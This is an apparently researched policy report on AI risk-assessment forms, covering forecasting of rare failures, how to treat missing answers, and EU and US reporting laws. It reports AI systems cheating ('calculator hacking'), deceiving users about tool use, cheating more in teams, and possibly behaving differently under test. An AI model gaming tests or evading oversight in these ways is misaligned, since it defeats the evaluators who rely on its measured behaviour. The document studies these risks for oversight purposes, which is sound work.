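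**Compounding risk** appears only when something else also goes wrong. Suppose the model misreads 5 percent of scanned résumés, but recruiters catch the mistakes. A separate fault sends 1 percent of rejection letters before a recruiter has looked. If the two problems are unrelated, both affect 1 scanned résumé in 2,000. If heavy traffic causes both, they could affect as many as 1 in 100. The developer would find the misreading and the software firm would find the early letters, and each might reasonably call its own fault minor.

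### What people have managed to forecast

Forecasts of AI's abilities have a poor recent record. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

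Todd attributes part of the error to misreading test scores. These scores often follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent is followed by a rise to 8 percent after another equal step, but people tend to expect 6 percent. Todd had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again, and it did not.

The same forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. A risk assessment form is about effects on people, and a developer that knew in 2025 how good AI would become at mathematics might still have overestimated its effect on jobs. However, "no large effect" is a vague forecast about whole economies, and it could be true even if a model kept older accountants in one city from finding work.

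Narrower forecasts about a particular model have done better. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They start by estimating the chance that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even if the chance is tiny. They then convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The highest scores tend to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in use. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The line then predicts about 0.6 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 2 percent for the worst in 100,000.

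Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer could still tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in a million.

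The forecasting method depends on the test containing the same kinds of prompt as real use. Jones and colleagues had a model generate their prompts from set instructions, so they probably varied less than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

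Better forecasting cannot fully solve this if common prompts contain little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models so that their worst results would follow the line more closely. This cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On real toxic prompts with a small model, the typical improvement was only about threefold.

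Small differences in wording can also make a model's effects harder to predict. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewriting a harmful request without changing its meaning can shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Estimates from many requests together still gave a good approximation of the risk from new ones. Developers therefore reveal very little about a model's risk by reporting its response to one prompt, but an average over thousands can be useful.

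Williams and colleagues predicted how often ChatGPT would misbehave in more ordinary ways. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They counted how often the new replies fell into each of 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving a user about the model's use of tools. After the new model was released, they counted the same categories in real use.

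For disallowed content, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts. Over 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as using the method.

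The researchers' largest error was in predicting a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, particularly in how tools worked. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

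Developers without their own records of conversations can use public collections. Williams and colleagues found that these gave weaker but still informative predictions, so an outside assessor could use them to check a developer's forecast or make one for a downloadable model. Assessing résumé ranking would require a separate collection, because people rarely enter 200 applications into a public chatbot.

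A form could also show each forecast for the previous version beside the rate observed after release. For calculator hacking, it would show a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and an observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000, so a buyer would know to ask what the developer had changed before relying on the next forecast.

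## How to treat missing answers about predictability

Suppose the résumé developer answers every question on its form except whether the recruitment product keeps learning after release. The estimate of 2,000 lost interviews a year now depends on something the reviewer doesn't know. The reviewer could ignore the gap, assume the worst, guess or refuse to continue. The best choice depends partly on why the answer is missing.

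### Five kinds of gap

Doctors have the same problem with patient records. A blood test result may be missing because the patient didn't need the test, because nobody did it, or because the result is confidential. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), part of an international standard for health data, lists codes for such reasons that a computer system can store in place of the missing value. A risk assessment form could use a similar list.

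| Kind of gap | Closest health-data code | Example for résumé ranking | What a reviewer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Not applicable | The product uses one agent, so it has no team to test | No extra risk, if other facts on the form confirm this |
| Not known | Asked but unknown | The developer cannot tell which software firms retrain the model | The estimate has a real limit, but someone else may know the answer |
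| Not tested | Not performed | Nobody has tried the model with a search tool | No evidence either way, though the developer could have obtained some |
| Withheld for secrecy | Masked | The developer won't describe how it disguises its tests | An answer probably exists, and an assessor could check it in confidence |
| Omitted without a reason | Asked but declined | The box is empty | Any of the above, or an answer the developer would rather hide |

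"Not applicable" is the easiest of these answers to misuse because it can remove a question. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire*, which covers AI and fundamental rights, lets teams leave some questions out of the risk calculation if they don't apply. But it also offers "not applicable" as an answer to how a team plans to update its system, for use when an outside company supplies the model or when updates would be too expensive and unnecessary. A product that nobody updates will keep whatever bias it has, so the question still applies. The questionnaire does at least require the team to give that answer a risk level between 2 and 9. A developer that answers "not applicable" should also state the fact that shows the question doesn't apply.

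People also confuse "not known" with "not tested". A developer that has published its model's weights may never learn who retrained the model, but it could probably find out within days how the model ranks scanned résumés. A reviewer can separate the two by asking who could find the answer and what that would take. Forms could usefully borrow two more codes from HL7's list, "temporarily unknown" for a test that is still running and "not asked" for an old form that had no question about teams of agents.

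A developer who needs to protect a secret can often give a less detailed answer. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) recommends this where full details would help people game a system or let competitors copy it. The résumé developer could write that the product learns every week from recruiters' corrections, without explaining how.

If even that reveals too much, an outsider can read the full answer in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working within AI companies, suggests that these evaluators state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. An employer would then know whether the withheld information matters to the conclusions without learning what it is. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported a similar division, giving general findings to a wide audience and detailed scenarios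 to trusted technical bodies.

The reviewer learns least from an empty box. The easiest response is to return the form with the five options and ask the developer to pick one.

### What to put in place of a missing answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the 65 risk questions, the lowest score means the least risk, so a department that doesn't know whether its algorithm keeps learning can get a lower risk score than one that knows it does. The instruction has the opposite effect on the 41 mitigation questions, where the lowest score means no credit and a department that isn't sure whether it has an audit trail gets the same score as one that has none.

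The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already had this rule in an earlier version with only 51 risk questions. The rule makes some sense at the start of a project, when a department hasn't designed much of the system yet. But by the second assessment, just before the system goes into use, "unknown" more often means that nobody checked.

The University of California has nearly the opposite rule. The UC AI Council, in its guide to assessing AI for administrative work, tells staff to treat an element as a risk if they lack the information to assess it or if the supplier refuses to disclose it. Two of the guide's 13 risks concern systems that change over time. If a supplier won't say whether its product keeps learning, the university would count that as a risk. It could still reduce the risk by defining how much change is acceptable and monitoring the product for changes beyond that limit.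 The guide doesn't specify how large a risk a missing answer is, so a campus that rates risks from 1 to 5 could reasonably enter a 3 or a 5.

The choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose a Canadian department scores 40 of the 169 risk points, and the questions it can't answer are worth up to 12 more. In the table, the "count as a risk" rule adds all 12 points, which is the strictest way to apply it.

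| Rule for the unknown answers | Score | Percentage | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the lowest-scoring option | 40 of 169 | 23.7 | I |
| Leave the questions out | 40 of 157 | 25.5 | Between I and II |
| Borrow from a similar system that scored 2 points | 42 of 169 | 24.9 | I |
| Count them as a risk | 52 of 169 | 30.8 | II |
| Report best and worst cases | 40 to 52 of 169 | 23.7 to 30.8 | I or II |
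| Stop the assessment | None | None | None until someone answers |

Four of the 12 points would be enough to reach Level II. Even if the department has earned the 15 percent deduction for its safeguards, the worst case is 44.2 points, or 26.2 percent, which is still Level II. The safeguards the department actually uses may therefore depend on the unanswered questions.

Leaving an unanswered question out of the score amounts to assuming that its answer would have been about as risky as the average of the others. That is a poor assumption if developers skip the questions with embarrassing answers.

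Answers borrowed from a similar model are more reliable for some facts than for others. An employer's older product may show how often recruiters overrule a ranking, but be a poor guide to what a new model can do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to break into the simulated company network did not predict its successors' results well. The rates of everyday misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's predecessor were more useful for predicting those of GPT-5.4. A reviewer should therefore ask which older model the answer came from and why the new model is expected to give the same result, and should be reluctant to accept a borrowed answer about abilities.

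The strictest rule is to stop the assessment. MediaLaws' questionnaire requires this when a team answers "No" to certain questions, such as whether anyone has analysed the input data for bias or plans to test performance. This prevents a good score elsewhere from hiding a basic omission. Stopping for every unknown would be excessive, because no developer could list every future use of a general-purpose model.

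### Taking a range into a decision

Reporting the best and worst cases is more honest than choosing one number, but the reviewer still has to decide what to do. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a closely related problem. An organisation runs an AI agent and wants to add a gate, a rule that blocks actions a second model scores as too risky. It has records of the agent working without the gate and needs to know how much harm the agent would do with the gate in place.

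The researchers replay each recorded episode up to the first action that the gate would have blocked. Three things can happen:

- The gate blocks nothing, so the record already contains the result.
- The gate ends the episode, so only the harm done before that point counts.
- The gate refuses the action and lets the agent try again, so no record shows what would have happened next.

The third case is equivalent to a missing answer. The researchers count all those episodes as harmless to get the lowest possible rate of harm, then count them all as harmful to get the highest. The full range goes into the decision, with no guess at a single value within it.

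The researchers tried this with 7,200 recorded episodes of an agent working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They defined harm as breaking a rule they had set for the sandbox. They decided beforehand to approve a gate only if the agent caused harm in at most 25 percent of episodes and completed at least 37 percent of its tasks.

| Rate of harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the records alone | 24.4 to 34.5% | 10.0 to 45.1% |
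| Estimate after new runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Rate with the gate in use | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Approve |

The records were not enough to make either decision, because both ranges include the 25 percent limit. A single figure would have hidden this. Assuming the best would have led to a mistake about gate 1, since 24.4 percent is below the limit, and assuming the worst would have led to one about gate 2, since 45.1 percent is far above it.

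It also showed which episodes to rerun. Starting from saved copies of the sandbox, the researchers reran only those in which a gate would have blocked something. The new estimates led to the correct decision on both gates. With the records already available, the reruns took 15 percent of the computing calls needed to test both gates in full, and half the calls needed for a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

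A reviewer can use the same approach on a form. If questions about learning account for 10 of the Canadian department's 12 unknown points, an algorithm that doesn't learn will score at most 42, which means Level I, and one that learns in the riskiest way will score at least 50, which means Level II. The other missing answers can't change either result, so the reviewer should pursue the questions about learning and can ignore the rest.

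More data does not always narrow the range. In another test, Zhao and colleagues calculated the highest rate of harm consistent with 300 episodes for a gate that ends episodes. The result was 6.4 percent when they had a record of when each harm occurred and 15.9 percent when they did not, because without the times nobody could tell whether a harm came before or after the gate would have ended the episode. Thousands more episodes without those times would not have solved this. Similarly, an employer that records rejections but not whether a recruiter looked at them first will never learn how much the recruiters' checks help. A form should therefore require the developer to say what it will record after release.

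The method also shows that old records provide little information about a new model. When the researchers gave a new model the same starting points, it repeated none of 99 recorded episodes exactly. It could still have caused about as much harm overall, but only new runs could show that.

These results come from two fairly small models doing programming and airline booking tasks, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight. The ranges are also reliable only if nothing else changes. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, it abandoned its work more often than expected from the records.

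### Whether silence is bad news

A reviewer who can't get an answer may still learn something from the refusal. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently developed the classic argument for this in 1981. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarises their result, which is that everyone ends up disclosing everything if readers are sceptical of silence.

Suppose five developers sell résumé models that deny qualified older applicants an interview 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent of the time. Each developer knows its figure and can prove it. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 3 percent, so the developers with 1 and 2 percent gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 4 percent, so the developer with 3 percent publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5 percent, so the developer with 4 percent also publishes. Only the developer with 5 percent is still silent,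 and buyers can infer its figure from its silence.

Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that it is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can advertise favourable test scores while saying little about limitations. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that even in theory, partial disclosure or none can be a stable outcome in many situations.

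One reason is that readers don't know whether the developer has an answer to hide. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this point to work by Ronald Dye in 1985. Suppose that each of the five developers had only an even chance of having tested its model. Developers whose tests found 1, 2 or 3 percent publish, while those that found 4 or 5 percent stay quiet and blend in with those that never tested. Buyers who reason correctly then assume

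(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 3.4 percent

for any silent developer. The 0.5 is the chance that a developer didn't test, and the 0.2 is the chance that it tested and got a bad result. The worst developer now looks much better than it is.

Separating "not tested" from "withheld" helps buyers interpret a missing answer, but only if someone could check the developer's test records. If developers were honest, buyers would assume 3 percent for "not tested" and close to 5 percent for "withheld". But a developer with a bad result would then have a reason to tick "not tested".

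Companies may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to a bad result. Disclosure costs money and can lead to lawsuits. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored only 32 percent on risk disclosure, less than on capabilities, and the index mentions liability as a likely reason. Silence is also less informative when almost every company is silent. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies acknowledge no AI risks in public. Outsiders can't tell which of them manage the risks quietly and which don't manage them, and a company that does disclose risks may attract criticism instead of credit.

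Fear of competitors is another reason an answer may be missing. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI laboratory that finds a dangerous capability. If the laboratory warns people, they can protect themselves, but a rival may guess that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own work. In the model, the laboratory issues the warning only if the benefit exceeds the cost of preparing it plus the expected loss from the rival's response.

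In a simple example, a warning is worth 50 to a laboratory, the rival always speeds up after one, and the burden of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An advanced laboratory that would lose 40 from the rival's response will issue a warning only when the burden is below 10, which happens 10 percent of the time. A less advanced laboratory that would lose only 20 will issue one 30 percent of the time.

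A blank answer about new abilities may mean that the developer is protecting a lead. This shouldn't reassure reviewers much, because the most advanced models may also be the most dangerous. Reviewers could offer the developer a private way to answer. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. There are no data yet on whether real laboratories behave this way.

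The argument also depends on readers being sceptical enough, and many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers assumed the worst about withheld information less often than they should have, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, senders predicted this leniency accurately, and those who expected more of it withheld more.

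An employer may buy recruitment software only once every few years and never learn which applicants the model wrongly rejected, so it gets almost none of the feedback that made players more sceptical. Professional buyers may be warier than people playing a game, but a form shouldn't depend on readers being suspicious of blanks. It can print the worst-case score beside each blank, so that a hurried reader sees how bad the missing answer could be.

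### What each rule rewards

Developers will adapt to whatever rule a reviewer uses. If the reviewer counts unknown answers as low risk, developers have a reason not to investigate. For example, a team that suspects its product learns bias from recruiters gets a better score by never checking. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) cites experiments in which people avoided information that would have made a selfish choice harder to justify, and used their uncertainty as an excuse.

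Lawyers may encourage the same habit. Casper and colleagues cite advice to companies on writing documents that limit the risk of lawsuits, including a warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later sway a jury. Unless somebody requires records and examines them, a company has a reason not to write down what its staff suspect.

To see how much the rule can matter, suppose a bias test costs $50,000 and half of all products pass. A large developer hopes to make $1 million from a contract, and a small one $80,000.

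| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blank counts as low risk: profit without a test | $1 million | $80,000 |
| Blank counts as low risk: expected profit with a test | $450,000 | $10,000 loss |
| Blank counts as worst case: profit without a test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Blank counts as worst case: expected profit with a test | $450,000 | $10,000 loss |

Neither developer tests under the lenient rule, while under the harsh rule the large developer tests but the small one gives up the contract, even though its product had an even chance of passing. A reviewer can reduce the burden of testing on small firms without lowering the standard. Several firms could share one test of the model they all use, or a firm could start with one employer whose recruiters check every ranking, and use the results as its test.

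Giving missing answers a middle score encourages developers that expect a worse score to leave the answer blank. For example, if a reviewer assigns a missing answer 6 penalty points out of a possible 12, a developer that expects to score 9 will leave the box empty. Only assigning the worst plausible score removes this advantage. The reviewer can still treat an honest "not tested" better than an unexplained blank, for example by giving the developer time to finish the test before deciding.

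A harsh rule also encourages developers to fill the box with useless answers such as "We monitor the model continuously". The thousands of untouched templates on Hugging Face show how easily a form can contain text but no information. A reviewer can guard against this by accepting only answers that could turn out to be wrong, such as "we retrain the model monthly and last tested it for age bias on 3 November". Anything vaguer should count as an omission.

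*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares a rule that makes firms reveal everything they know about their products' risks with one that lets them withhold it. Firms investigate more if they can withhold unfavourable results, and society may sometimes be better off as a consequence. The difference between the rules disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was.

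More investigation isn't always better, though. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that the freedom to keep quiet can make people spend too much on finding things out, and favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that compulsory disclosure no longer gives ideal results when owners know more than buyers before any investigation, as AI developers certainly do.

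These arguments mainly count against the rule "report what you know", because a developer can satisfy it by knowing nothing. They are much weaker against the rule "answer or accept the worst case", because a developer gains nothing under it by staying ignorant. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* similarly treats a duty to disclose as a way to produce information as well as reveal it.

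Disclosure can have other drawbacks. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of problems with medical devices. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17 percent, mostly because firms reacted to what they learned about competitors' products. Some of the abandoned devices might have been dangerous, so the fall didn't necessarily harm patients. But it is a reason to ask developers only for answers that affect a decision.

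If developers stay quiet because they fear lawsuits, harsher scoring may not be enough. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed safe harbours, which would protect a developer that reports a risk before finding a remedy. This protection should cover the reporting and not the harm itself. Otherwise, a developer could avoid responsibility for a biased model by mentioning the bias on a form.

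### Whether one gap should widen every estimate

On a points form, a missing answer usually affects only its own item. Canada's nine questions about the algorithm are worth a combined 15 points, about 9 percent of the total. A project that scores 10 percent on the other questions would stay in Level I even with the worst possible answers about whether its algorithm keeps learning and whether anyone can explain its outputs.

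If the résumé product keeps learning, the model will soon differ from the one the developer tested. The estimates for age bias, privacy leaks and errors with scanned documents may all be out of date, so a reviewer could widen the range around every estimate on the form instead of adding points to one item.

The case for this is strongest when the missing answer concerns the tests themselves. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that tests will probably become uninformative if evaluators ignore the possibility that an AI system adjusts its behaviour to the tests. If a developer doesn't explain how it checked for this, the doubt affects everything it measured. Adding a point under "deception" wouldn't show that the other figures are also in doubt.

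Widening also allows for surprises in both directions, while extra points can only raise the estimated risk. Vaid's agents cheated far more often in teams than alone, so tests of single agents underestimated the risk. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse when a second agent took over work that another had begun. Tests from a clean start suggested that the second agent would cause harm in 17.8 percent of cases, but the actual rate was 11.5 percent.

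The same gap will not widen every estimate equally. Suppose the developer thinks its figure of 2,000 lost interviews could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and that learning after release could independently change it by a factor of 3. If both errors are lognormal, they combine as

exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.7

The range widens from 1,000–4,000 to about 550–7,300. For an estimate that could already be wrong by a factor of 10, the same calculation raises that factor only to about 13. A missing answer therefore widens the range proportionally more for estimates that looked more precise.

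The errors also share a cause, so they may not cancel out when a reviewer adds up the harms. If learning makes the product worse, it may increase age bias, sex bias and errors with foreign qualifications at the same time.

But "every estimate" goes too far, because some figures don't depend on the missing fact.

| Missing answer | Estimates to widen | Example of an estimate to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
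| Whether the model learns after release | Bias, accuracy and privacy | Electricity already used in training |
| Whether people can download the model | Misuse, and any harm that the developer's safeguards limit | Bias in the version that the developer hosts |
| Whether the model acts unsupervised | Harms that a person might catch, with a higher central estimate too | Pay of the people who labelled the data |
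| Whether the model behaves differently under test | Everything based on tests | Rates measured in ordinary use |

If a reviewer widened all of these estimates by the same amount, readers of the form couldn't tell which figures were still reliable. Widening also has no effect if the decision depends only on the middle of the range. The reviewer has to compare the upper end with the limit, because otherwise a developer could leave out an awkward answer and still pass.

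Nobody has established how much wider a range should become when a particular answer is missing. The developer's earlier forms may help if they show how far its forecasts were from the rates observed later. Otherwise the reviewer can apply the backwards sensitivity test to the missing answer. With an estimate of 2,000 lost interviews and a limit of 3,000, the product would fail if its learning increased the harm by half. That could easily happen, so the reviewer should insist on an answer. If the limit were 50,000, the harm would have to grow to 25 times the estimate before the answer mattered, and a reviewer with many other forms to read could reasonably proceed without it.

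## Who checks the form and what the law requires

A reviewer needs some way to make a developer answer. A large customer can refuse to buy the model, and a government can require reports by law. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws requiring reports for the most powerful models, although two of the state laws take effect only in January 2027. These laws mainly address disasters, so the developer of the résumé-ranking model could obey all three state laws without telling employers anything about how the model treats older applicants.

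### What developers must report

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may also show compliance in other ways, so a developer that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties.

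A signatory sends the AI Office a framework describing its general approach to managing risk, and a report on each model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of that part of the Code, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training or a wider release. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and state its assumptions. Reviewers can later compare that estimate with what happened.

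Signatories update a model report when something seriously weakens their case for accepting the risk. They update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

In the United States, California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois followed in July. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical.

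All three state laws apply to a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. If the résumé developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but the state laws would not apply to it.

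SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A model card containing this information meets the requirement. Large developers must also publish a framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

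The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of this word for word. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the Act's duties | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
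| Who receives the model report | AI Office | The public | The public | The public |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, where relevant, national regulators | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
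| Outside check | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer says whether it used any | Developer says whether it used any | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

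New York's requirements may change the most, because the new office can consider adding reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, require more information after an incident. California gave its emergency office no such general power over what developers publish.

### How far the duties reach beyond catastrophe

All three states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Under this definition, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

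Unfair hiring falls outside this definition no matter how many people it affects. Suppose bias in the résumé model leads to 12,000 people being denied an interview over three years. Nobody dies, there is no single incident, and none of the model's behavior is on the list. The developer could leave the bias out of its transparency report without breaking any of the three laws. The report's section on intended uses and restrictions is more helpful to an employer, who can at least check whether the developer forbids automated hiring decisions.

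California's SB 53 also leaves out systems that governments use to profile or score people, even when the score can lead to a fraud accusation or the loss of a public service (CalMatters, 2025).

The EU's Code goes further, but it may not cover hiring bias. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the drafters of the safety chapter describe systemic risks as mainly those specific to the most advanced capabilities. Models much weaker than today's best have ranked résumés unfairly, so a developer could argue that hiring bias is not a systemic risk and leave it out.

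The AI Act deals with ordinary risks through its rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI in employment, education and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The most significant change, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), was to postpone many of these rules. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

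One of the postponed duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to complete it before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also send the results to a national regulator and update the assessment when the facts in it change.

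This is close to the form a rejected applicant would want an employer to fill in. But Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council that ranks applicants would have to complete the assessment, but a supermarket chain would not. The supermarket would rely mostly on the recruitment software firm, which from the same date has to manage risks to fundamental rights as the provider of a high-risk system.

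Canada's questionnaire now covers rights, health and income, but only federal departments have to complete it. So as of December 2026, the most detailed compulsory reports are about very rare disasters, while compulsory reports on everyday harm either cover only government or have not started.

### What a false or missing statement costs

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same words. None of the three laws punishes a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. That seems fair for risk estimates, since an honest estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten.

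Every frontier developer has to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois cover only large ones. Only the state attorney general can bring a case for a penalty.

These sums are small for a large company. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue can earn an extra $20 million by understating a risk and releasing its model a month early. Even if it were certain to receive a single $1 million penalty, it would still be $19 million better off. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission could fine the same company up to $300 million, so a 10 percent chance of the full fine would outweigh the gain. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a fine well below it could still matter to such a company.

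Article 101 also covers a developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This is the closest these laws come to penalising a single missing answer. The state laws penalise a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, but the document only has to contain summaries, so a developer that never mentions whether its model learns after release has probably complied.

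The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may matter more for statements about social harm. It can act against deceptive claims about almost any product, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. It usually asks whether a claim or omission would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

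The inquiry tests whether existing law applies to what developers publish about safety. If it does, a developer whose model card falsely reports "no measurable age bias" could face legal action in the United States even without a law on AI risk reports. The inquiry itself is not evidence that either company misled its customers.

The same result could make forms worse. Proving that a precise claim was false is much easier than proving that silence was misleading, so a cautious lawyer may tell the developer to delete the bias figures and write that the model "may contain errors". A compulsory list of questions would prevent this, because leaving the figures out would then also carry a legal risk.

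### Models that only the developer uses

A risk report published with a model's release comes too late to address risks from using the model before then. Delaney notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. During that time, a model may write the company's code or run its experiments with fewer restrictions than a customer would face.

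California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state office must agree to the change. Illinois also gives its agency a say in the schedule.

With three months between reports, a company can release a model before the state receives a scheduled summary of its internal use. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and the release is equally likely to come at any point in the 13-week quarter, the chance that a reporting date falls within those six weeks is only 46 percent. More than half of such models would reach the public before the state received a summary. A developer could avoid this by reporting when it starts to use a much more capable model, whatever the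 date.

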